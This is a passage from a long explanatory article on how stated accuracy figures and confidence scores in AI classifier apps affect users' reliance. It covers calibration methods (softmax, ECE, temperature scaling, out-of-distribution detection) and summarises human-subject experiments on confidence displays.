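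Nearly all the participants were in this position, since only 68 of the 1,994 matched or beat the model in the first half. The higher figures therefore probably improved people's predictions on average, even though "95%" was well above the advice's actual accuracy of 80%. But the higher figures increased reliance regardless of how good the advice was. In the second experiment, they did so in the first half even when the model was right only 55% of the time.

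### When the results don't match the claim

That second experiment had 757 participants and tested a model that did much worse or much better than 80%. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and the researchers chose dates for which it was right 55% or 100% of the time. After the results screen, people who had seen a perfect record still followed the model more if they had read "90%" than if they had read "60%". Among those who had seen 55%, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference (p = 0.51).

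A stated accuracy figure can still influence people after they have seen the model perform poorly. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Everyone then saw the same 20 predictions in the second half. People who had seen a better record followed the model more, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure also affected how much people followed the model, even among those who had seen it get 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that the effect reappeared because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

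This behaviour is fairly sensible. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so people who saw a score of 80% had reason to keep giving the stated figure some weight. The same model would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20, so people who saw 55% were right to doubt that the 90% applied to the cases in front of them.

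Real users may stop checking much sooner. About one in 12 users of a 90% accurate app will get at least two wrong answers in their first five, and might give up on it. Yin and colleagues therefore want designers to explain that a short run of results is weak evidence of a model's accuracy.

In all ten groups, people also agreed with the model more often after seeing the results screen, an effect that consumer apps rarely reproduce. This included the groups that had read "95%" and then learned that the model had scored 80%. An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model's score with their own, which was usually worse. Comparing it with the stated 95% should have made them agree less.

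The one exception was people who had read "90%" and then seen the model get 55% right. Even those who had scored below 55% themselves did not clearly increase their reliance, and a big enough disappointment may outweigh the comparison with their own score. Yin and colleagues suggest that apps could set expectations by asking people to answer for themselves before seeing the model's prediction, but this helps only if the app can later tell them who was right.

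### A confidence score next to the accuracy figure

Many users will see both a stated accuracy and a confidence score. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task with both. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, the model got 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right, and its confidence on every prediction was either low (50–80%) or high (80–100%). Each combination had its own group, making eight in all. After each date, participants also entered how likely they thought the model was to be right.

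Before the results screen, people thought the model's answers were more likely to be right when it displayed high confidence. In the groups whose model went on to score 55%, the increase was 7.2 percentage points. High confidence had no reliable effect on whether people followed the answers. In the same groups, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased people's belief that the answers were right by only 2.7 points, but increased switching to the model's answers by 5.5 points.

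The next table shows the effects after the results screen as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | High confidence instead of low | Stated 90% instead of 60% | Observed 95% instead of 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the answers are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing with the model | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
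| Switching to the model's answer | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.77 |

The accuracy people observed influenced their behavior most. The comparison slightly exaggerates its effect, because the two observed accuracies are 40 percentage points apart and the two stated ones only 30, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in switching.

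The large effect of confidence on belief may be partly an artefact of how the experiment measured belief. The screen showed the model's confidence as a number between 0 and 1, then asked for the participant's own belief on the same scale, so some people may have used the model's number as a starting point. Rechkemmer and Yin also suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's opinion of itself. The experiment doesn't test whether confidence scores help people tell good answers from bad ones, because each participant saw either all high scores or all low ones.

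The experiment supports one of the earlier findings: after participants saw the results screen, a higher stated accuracy increased switching and self-reported trust only if the model had done well. This pattern has now appeared in two separate samples, but both came from the same website and did the same task, and Yin worked on both studies.

### Explaining the figure, or breaking it up

Stating a model's accuracy often increases reliance less than a developer might hope. Users told that a model was 60% or 70% accurate relied on it no more than users given no figure, and a claim of 90% had little or no effect on people who had just seen the model fail. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes similar findings from earlier research, noting that stating a system's accuracy can increase reliance up to a point, but less than seeing the system give right answers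 does.

One possible reason is that people don't understand what the percentage means. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used analogies to make stated accuracy easier to understand in the context of loan approvals. Their published data include people's decisions before and after the AI's advice, so readers can check whether an explained figure changes choices as well as understanding. The two don't always change together; in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, confidence scores changed what people believed about the answers without reliably changing what they did.

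Another approach is to replace the single figure with several. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases, with 225 participants who worked on fake reviews, satellite images or photos of birds. The descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, partly by helping people spot the AI's failures and partly by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

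Users who see only an overall figure may not make such corrections unprompted. Yin and colleagues describe a study in which people chose between algorithms for predicting reoffending. Participants paid most attention to the size of the training data, who had made the algorithm and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant. A dark-skinned user who judged a skin app by those standards could rate it highly because it was trained on a huge collection of photos, even if the photos were of pale skin and the app worked badly for that user.

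### Apps that never reveal the right answer

A stated accuracy figure is likely to have the most influence in apps where users are least able to check it. In the speed-dating experiments, the figure had its greatest influence in the first half, and many app users remain in the same position as those participants because they never find out whether the model was right. This is true of someone who photographs a mushroom and leaves it in the wood, most people whose skin app says "harmless", and a teacher who pastes an essay into an authorship detector.

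They do get some evidence, but it is a poor guide. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that people who have no information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. The teacher will think well of a detector that confirms their suspicions, whether or not those suspicions are right. The app can also cause some of this agreement, since the jacket-and-laptop participants tended to accept whatever label they were shown when they had no firm view.

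Users who do learn whether an app was right may learn it only about certain answers. The skin app described earlier is right about 900 of 1,000 photos and issues 116 warnings, 18 of them correct. Suppose everyone who gets a warning sees a doctor and nobody else does. Of the 116 people who find out whether the app was right, 98 learn that it was wrong, so an app with 90% accuracy looks wrong 84% of the time to the only users who can check. The app's worst mistakes are the two melanomas it missed, and those two users don't find out.

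For mushrooms, the bias can run the other way. A forager who eats what the app calls a field mushroom and feels fine will probably count that as a correct answer, even if it was some other edible species, so harmless mistakes improve the app's reputation.

Users may also get too little feedback to notice that a figure is misleading. Suppose a bird app advertises 90% accuracy but is right about only 70% of one group of users' photos, perhaps because they photograph distant birds in poor light. If each user in the group checks five answers against a field guide, about 53% of them will find at least four correct and have no good reason to doubt the advertised figure.

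People also seem to learn how accurate an AI is more slowly than the evidence allows. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate that the evidence justified, and they relied on the AI mainly according to how accurate they believed it to be. The study examines how beliefs move from task to task, so it doesn't replicate the speed-dating experiments, but it suggests that a false first impression could survive a fair amount of contrary experience.

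Impressions also carried over between tasks. When someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This is a particular concern for general-purpose assistants. Someone who has watched an assistant correct their grammar all week may trust it more when asking it to identify a mushroom, even though it could be much less accurate at that task and they may never find out.

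## How is a confidence score made, and when does it match reality?

Users who never learn whether an app was right can't check its confidence scores. Developers can test the app on photos whose correct labels they know, compare its scores with how often the app was right, and adjust the scores before users see them.

### From raw outputs to percentages

For each photo, the last layer of a neural network produces one raw number, called a logit, for every label on its list. A higher logit means a better match with that label. Logits can be negative and don't add up to any fixed total, so classifiers typically convert them into percentages with a formula called softmax:

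score for label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit for label k, K is the number of labels, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z.

For one photo, a mushroom app that covers only three species might compute 4 for the field mushroom, 2 for the horse mushroom and 1 for the death cap. The exponentials of these numbers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The field mushroom's score is 54.6 / 64.7, or 84%. The horse mushroom gets 11% and the death cap 4%, and the app displays "field mushroom, 84%".

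The formula does not take into account how often the app is right. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 always give a confidence score of 84%, even if the app is wrong about half of the photos that produce them.

### Comparing scores with results

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* writes perfect calibration, the match between scores and results described earlier, as a conditional probability:

Pr(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

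Developers can't test exactly whether confidence scores match accuracy, because very few answers have the same score. Instead, they group answers with similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

Here are the results for 100 test photos in two bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
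| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. In the example, the 60% bin is on the diagonal and the 95% bin is well below it.

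Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, by averaging the gaps and weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = (60/100) × |0.80 − 0.95| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

Because ECE is an average, it can hide the gap that matters most, which here is the 15-point error in the bin where users have most reason to follow the app. ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so an app that is too cautious could have the same ECE of 0.09.

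A low ECE doesn't make the scores useful, either. The app in the example gets 72 of the 100 photos right. If it displayed "72%" for every photo, its ECE would be zero, but users would learn no more than they would from an accuracy figure.

### Correcting the scores with a temperature

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the field mushroom's score falls from 84% to 63%. The scores for the other two species rise to 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so the app gives the same answer and its accuracy doesn't change. A temperature below 1 raises the top score instead, to 98% at T = 0.5.

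Developers choose T using labelled photos held out of training. For each candidate temperature, they take the score the classifier gives each photo's correct label and compute a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that score. They keep the temperature with the lowest total penalty.

This penalty favors confidence scores that match how often the model is right. Suppose an app chooses between two species in each of ten photos and gets eight right. If it is 99% confident every time, each right answer adds 0.01 to the penalty and each wrong one adds 4.6, for a total of 9.3. At 80% confidence the total is 5.0, and at 60% it is 5.9. The total is lowest at 80%, the share of photos the app gets right.

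Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration with a single temperature. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that it cut the ECE from 9.19% to 1.85% for a network that distinguishes 200 species of birds. Other methods adjust scores more flexibly. One is isotonic regression, which maps each score to a new value without reversing the scores' order. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce a rain forecaster's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but users' trust ratings showed no apparent change.

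### Are image classifiers still overconfident?

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the standard warning about overconfident networks, compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a newer 110-layer one on small images of 100 kinds of things. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older one. According to the paper, once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the training penalty by making the network more confident. The network then gives some very confident wrong answers on new images.

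Some later networks are underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their scores suggest. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six designs on ImageNet, a collection of web photos in 1,000 categories, and found that the three newest (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (0.038). After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt was the better calibrated of the two, with an ECE of 0.016 compared with 0.021.

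These results don't apply to every kind of photo. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) describes a skin classifier that needed a temperature of 2.5, which lowers scores considerably, so it must have been overconfident. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that designs based on convolution, an older technique that scans an image for small local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the design's age. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's age or accuracy whether its scores will be too high or too low.

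People also show photos to general-purpose AI models, which can state a confidence rating in their replies. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three such models rated their confidence in their own diagnoses from patients' photos. Each model's average rating across 318 cases was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of five, and ratings barely changed with how hard dermatologists had found the case. An app that sent users to a doctor only when the rating was low would miss many of the hard cases. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of general-purpose models on questions about medical images. All were overconfident, and larger versions were no better.

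### Right on average, wrong for one group

Calibration is measured across a set of answers, so confidence scores that are too low for some answers can offset scores that are too high for others. For example, a mushroom app might give 200 answers at 80% confidence, half for common species and half for poisonous lookalikes. It gets 95 of the common species and 65 of the lookalikes right. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers are right, which matches the 80% confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the scores are 15 points too low for the common species and 15 points too high for the lookalikes.

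Bird-sound classifiers have a similar problem. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on recordings from a range of habitats. One, Perch v2, had an ECE of 0.92% on the pooled recordings, but between 1.37% and 22.46% on the individual data sets. The pooled figure is better than every individual one, probably because each species is absent from most of the pooled recordings, and a score near zero for an absent bird is easy to get right.

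Using a single correction for all places can also make calibration worse. When Schwinger and colleagues fitted a temperature on one data set and applied it to another, the average underconfidence of a classifier called AudioProtoPNet grew from 1.2 to 12.4 percentage points. Corrections fitted separately for each species worked much better. These used Platt scaling, which divides each logit and also adds a constant, and needed only the first ten minutes of labelled recordings from each data set. Few users of these models are likely to do this. According to *Beyond Discrimination* (2026), scores from Perch v2 and BirdNET, another widely used bird-sound model, don't reflect real-world likelihoods, and users often choose thresholds arbitrarily.

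Evidence on skin tone is scarcer. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applied a statistical test to the winning model from a 2020 melanoma-detection contest, looking for miscalibration in any subgroup, including combinations such as older women. The test found at least one miscalibrated group in each of two data sets, and age was the patient characteristic most strongly linked to the errors. On the larger set, the model was more prone to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. However, the test allowed no margin for error, so it could flag a group whose scores were only slightly off.

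Only the smaller data set, with 603 images, recorded skin tone, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from palest to darkest. Just 22 images showed type IV, and none showed types V or VI. No one can tell from these data whether an 80% score means the same thing on dark skin as on pale skin.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) suggests summarizing such differences by subtracting the ECE for everyone from the ECE of the worst-calibrated group. It found no clear gap between demographic groups for one detector of faked videos, but its test set included only 70 people.

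Phone cameras differ in sharpness, noise and compression. Hekler and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by degrading ImageNet photos in 19 ways, each at five strengths. Temperatures fitted on the original photos still helped when the damage was mild. At the two highest strengths, temperature scaling made EVA's scores worse than leaving them uncorrected, adding 0.018 and 0.034 to the ECE. This probably happened because the correction raised EVA's overly cautious scores while the damage made its answers less accurate. A correction fitted on sharp photos from one phone could do similar harm on blurry photos from another.

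A score calibrated on one group can also be wrong for a group with a different base rate. Suppose a melanoma classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the marks are melanomas. A score of 80% there means odds of 4 to 1. If 2% of home users' marks are melanomas, the odds before the app scores a mark are 2 to 98 instead of even. Assuming that melanomas and harmless marks each look the same in both groups, a score of 80% then means odds of 4 × 2/98, or a chance of about 7.5%, but the app would still display "80%".

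Test labels are sometimes in doubt, but *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that calibration methods usually treat each one as certain. If two of three dermatologists call a rash eczema and the data set records only "eczema", a classifier that labels such photos eczema with 100% confidence can count as perfectly calibrated, although a third of the dermatologists disagree with it.

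### Things that aren't on the list

Softmax divides 100% among the app's known labels even when none of them fits. Suppose someone photographs a pine cone and the three-species mushroom app computes logits of −4, −6 and −7. All three species match far worse than they did with logits of 4, 2 and 1. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same, so the app again displays "field mushroom, 84%". Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it would lower the score to 63% for both photos.

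A large training set doesn't remove the problem. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) notes that SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 60 million images to recognize about 2,000 species, can't identify any species outside its training data.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch unfamiliar inputs. The app scores how unfamiliar a photo is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Developers set this threshold using photos of known things. The simplest version treats low softmax confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity.

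In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested several methods on a classifier that sorts apple leaves into healthy ones and four diseases with about 93% accuracy. Softmax confidence was worse than chance (50%) at distinguishing leaves from unrelated photos. A randomly chosen leaf got a higher score than a randomly chosen photo of a car only 48% of the time, and a higher score than a photo of a flower 42% of the time.

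One alternative is the energy score, which keeps the information about overall match that softmax discards:

energy = −ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Lower energy means a more familiar photo. The first mushroom photo has an energy of −4.2 and the pine cone +3.8, so a threshold at 0 would separate them. Switching to the energy score made almost no difference on Shah's leaf classifier until he retrained the network. He added 1,600 photos of unrelated objects and trained the network to give them high energy and leaves low energy. The retrained network ranked leaves as more familiar than cars 94% of the time and more familiar than flowers 95% of the time. Its accuracy on leaves fell by about one percentage point.

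Shah also tried replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, so that every score can be low at once. This needed no extra photos and raised the figures to 75% for cars and 79% for flowers. Adding an "unknown" label, with the unrelated photos as its training examples, worked almost perfectly.

Cars and flowers look very different from apple leaves, but a forager's most dangerous unknown is an unlisted mushroom that resembles a listed one. A closer comparison is a plankton study by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, which trained classifiers on some kinds of plankton and tested them on others, along with debris such as bubbles and fibres. The classifiers were 96–98% accurate on the kinds they were trained on. On everything else, their average confidence was still 71–82%, depending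 on the data set, and 28–50% of the unknown images received confidence scores above 90%. The mistakes followed a pattern, with one classifier labelling most bivalves (such as mussels) as gastropods (such as snails).

Rejecting unknown images can make a model worse at identifying known ones. Softmax confidence separated known from unknown plankton much better than it separated leaves from cars, but a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the unknown images would also have rejected 31–38% of the known ones. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports a smaller loss on one of the same data sets, where the method that was best at spotting unknowns rejected 80% of them and accuracy on known kinds fell from 98% to 92%. Losing that much accuracy to reject most unknowns might be worthwhile in a mushroom app.

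Using one threshold for all species may be part of the difficulty, because unknown species tend to resemble particular known ones. *CUBE* (2026) describes a method for insects that instead compares each doubtful photo with the known species it most resembles.

### What to check before showing the number

Developers who want to display "84%" need labelled photos, preferably from real users, that they did not use to train the classifier or choose the temperature. If the scores fail any of the following checks, developers can correct the scores or show something less exact instead, such as a short list of candidates.

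- Do the scores match the results at the levels where users are likely to act? Each bin needs plenty of photos of its own, because small samples are as unreliable here as they are for accuracy.
- Does the match hold for each dangerous species, each range of skin tones and each common type of phone? Where a group has too few photos to tell, developers have no basis for showing it a percentage.
- Is the mix of photos realistic? A score that developers calibrated on a half-malignant test set needs adjusting for a public in which melanoma is rare.
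- Are scores lower on photos that the app often gets wrong? If they are nearly constant, they add nothing to the accuracy figure.
- What happens with things outside the list? Developers should submit unlisted lookalikes as well as pine cones and coffee cups, and count how many get a high score.
- Do the scores still match after an update? A new model needs a new temperature, and so may an old model whose users have moved to new phones or new places.

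## Do well-calibrated confidence displays help people rely on the right answers?

Scores that pass these checks can help users see which of an app's answers are most likely to be wrong, but this is useful only if users have a more reliable way to get those answers.

### When it pays to follow only the confident answers

Suppose a birdwatcher can name 60% of birds without help. An app is confident about half of the birdwatcher's photos and gets 90% of those right. It is unsure about the other half and gets 50% of those right. The birdwatcher can follow every answer, or follow only the confident ones and name the other birds themselves.

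| | Confident half | Unsure half | All photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birdwatcher alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Following every answer | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Following only confident answers | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The extra five points come entirely from the unsure half, where the birdwatcher does better than the app:

gain over always following = share of unsure answers × (user's accuracy on them − app's accuracy on them) = 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.05

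However, photos that are hard for the app, such as distant birds in fog, are often hard for people too. If the birdwatcher is right about 70% of the confident half and 50% of the unsure half, their overall accuracy is still 60%, but following only the confident answers now gives 70%, the same as following all of them. The scores no longer help, even though they are perfectly calibrated and the birdwatcher uses them sensibly. If the birdwatcher were right about only 40% of the unsure half, following only the confident answers would be worse than following all of them.

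### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A confidence display can change how much people trust an app and how much they rely on it, though the two don't always change together. It can also change how well people tell the app's right answers from its wrong ones, and how often their final decisions are right. Getting better at spotting wrong answers doesn't always improve those decisions, because people who know nothing about the subject may reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

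Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, complain that researchers often use general trust ratings to judge whether trust is well placed, without tying those ratings to evidence of how the system performs.

### People followed the scores but got no more answers right

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) came close to testing the birdwatcher's strategy. The researchers asked 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, participants made 40 predictions, each time answering alone and then choosing between their own answer and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.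 The researchers had checked that these confidence scores matched the model's actual accuracy very well.

They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, which made low-confidence answers more common than usual. The model was right about 75% of these cases, compared with 84% of an ordinary test set.

Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw scores switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. The same thing happened among participants who had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the model's prediction. People understood the scores well enough to act on them, but their final accuracy did not measurably improve.

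Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and on average they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, including the lowest. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling those participants about it. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because the weakened model was still 83% accurate on the ordinary test set. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

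Better-informed users may benefit more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which people with AI help made more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. That would fit the arithmetic if they knew things the AI did not, but it is weak evidence that the scores would help someone with no medical training check a mole at home.

### Image classifiers with the display on and off

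Three experiments with images come closer to what consumer apps do. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted 192 distorted photos into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants gave an answer, saw the classifier's advice, answered again and then learned the correct answer. For 66 of them, the screen shaded the categories in darker or lighter green according to the classifier's confidence. The other 69 saw only its top answer. Within each group, people worked with one of three classifiers, one worse than an average person, one about as good and one better.

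The display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, had no clear effect with the middle one, and lowered the odds by 23% with the worst. If 70% of answers would have been right without the display, about 73% would be right with the best classifier and about 64% with the worst.

The display made people defer less to the best classifier, cutting the odds that they changed their answers by 30%, but they did better. It made them defer more to the worst classifier, raising those odds by 56%, and they did worse. A researcher who measured only reliance would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the display helped in each case.

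Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration explains the difference, because the least accurate classifier also had the least reliable confidence scores. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which could have helped or misled people whatever their confidence scores.

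In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) showed 74 people, mostly university students, 160 photos of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Half the photos were cropped and blurred, and the classifier was wrong about half of the full set. Each participant used four screens: one showing no confidence level, one with a percentage, one with red, yellow or green text, and one with a bar graph of the five most likely labels.

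Average trust was 44.7 out of 100 without confidence information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Whichever screen they saw, people accepted between 45% and 47% of the labels. No display made them noticeably better at accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones, even for blurred photos, where they accepted 60% of right labels and 31% of wrong ones. Half chose the bar graph as their favourite screen and only 7% chose the one without confidence information, although people spent nearly three seconds longer per photo with the graph. A developer who adds the graph because users prefer it might therefore see no change in their decisions.

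Unlike these two studies, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared calibrated confidence scores with uncalibrated ones, using photos of skin marks. Fifty people without medical training learned the warning signs of skin cancer and then judged 15 marks, three of them melanomas, before and after seeing a classifier's prediction. The classifier was right about 12. One group saw no confidence score, another saw the raw score, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated score as counts of similar cases.

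When confidence was shown as counts, people were more likely to switch to the classifier's answer if its confidence was high than if it was low, but this was not true with the raw or calibrated percentage. There was no sign that any display reduced over-reliance. When the classifier was wrong and disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 44% of the time without a score, 50% with the raw score, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with counts. Each figure comes from only 18 to 24 decisions, so the apparent increase may be chance.

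The classifier called one of the melanomas benign with a raw confidence of 94%, though 86% of participants had correctly called it cancer before seeing its answer. Calibration doesn't rule out such cases, because even a calibrated score can't show which confident answers are wrong.

### Correcting the scores, then correcting for the reader

Developers who recalibrate a model usually hope people will make better use of its scores. Nizri and colleagues tested whether people do, using the rain forecaster described earlier and a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. In the rain task, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the model's prediction and could change their rating. In both tasks, participants learned the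 actual outcome each time.

Calibration cut the loan model's expected calibration error from 0.064 to 0.006. The researchers measured how closely each participant's actions followed the predictions by correlating the two. These correlations were almost the same for calibrated and uncalibrated scores in both the loan and rain-forecast tasks. Trust ratings didn't clearly differ in either task.

The researchers also tried a correction based on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the perceived value of a stated probability p is:

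w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues took the value γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. They displayed more extreme numbers to cancel out this distortion, using an approximate formula that turns a calibrated 80% into 94% and 20% into 13%.

In both tasks, actions followed predictions more closely with this correction than with calibration alone. Trust ratings still didn't change, so asking people about trust would have missed the effect. A control group saw similar numbers paired with random outcomes, and its actions followed the predictions less closely. But people in that group could learn from the outcomes that the forecasts were useless, so the comparison doesn't rule out that more extreme numbers produce a stronger correlation simply because they are easier to tell apart.

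It is also unclear whether the closer match is an improvement. The rain task has no right answer, since one person might cancel a picnic at a 30% chance of rain and another at 70%. The loan task does, but the study doesn't report whether decisions became more accurate. The app would also display "94%" for answers that are right 80% of the time, which is hard to defend to a user who takes the number literally.

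The errors corrected in both tests of calibration were fairly small. The raw loan and rain scores were off by six to nine percentage points on average, and the raw and calibrated scores that Cao and colleagues displayed differed by about eight points. Few people would treat a mushroom labelled 88% differently from one labelled 80%, so these results don't show that larger errors are harmless.

### Probabilities, explanations and heatmaps

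Apps can also explain an answer in words, or use a heatmap to highlight the parts of the photo that influenced it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with showing predicted probabilities for every possible answer.

In their main visual experiment, 100 university students each attempted ten puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with probabilities, a written explanation or a heatmap. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They then repeated the experiment with 80 students and ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. This version left out heatmaps and added explanations written by experts.

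They counted how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often people recovered from its wrong ones. Recovery meant both rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one.

| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, with AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
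| LSAT, AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, with expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, with AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and extra information made no clear further difference. People who saw probabilities recovered from wrong answers more than twice as often as those who read explanations, but the differences in recovery between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

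The two groups' accuracy differed by only about 3.5 points, so accuracy alone would not have shown this contrast. Accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right on nine puzzles out of ten and people had accepted and recovered at the same rates, the explanation group would have been more accurate, 77% to 72%. Recovery matters most when the AI is often wrong, or when its rare mistakes are dangerous.

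On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations did best on every measure, and showing probabilities was no better than showing the answer alone. People can check a written argument against a written question more easily than against a puzzle made of shapes. ChatGPT-5 supplied the LSAT probabilities when asked for its confidence, and they were often very high for wrong answers. The puzzle probabilities were raw softmax scores. The experiment therefore compares explanations with scores that many apps could readily display, and calibrated scores might do better.

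A smaller experiment gave 27 students an AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding a written explanation or heatmap didn't improve accuracy, which was then 48.8%, but it raised their confidence in their own answers from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how the puzzle group that saw probabilities would have done if a simple rule had chosen between each person's answer and the AI's. The rule took the AI's answer when its top probability was more than ten points above the next, and otherwise kept the person's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, compared with the 75.8% that people accepted, though recovery would have fallen slightly, to 31.2%. The result rests on ten puzzles, but it suggests that the scores contained useful information that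 people ignored, and that people lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

### Whether people can read the signal

People might ignore a confidence score because they can't interpret it, or because they give more weight to their own judgment. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) removed people's own knowledge from the task to isolate interpretation. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer for the most common colour and its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help.

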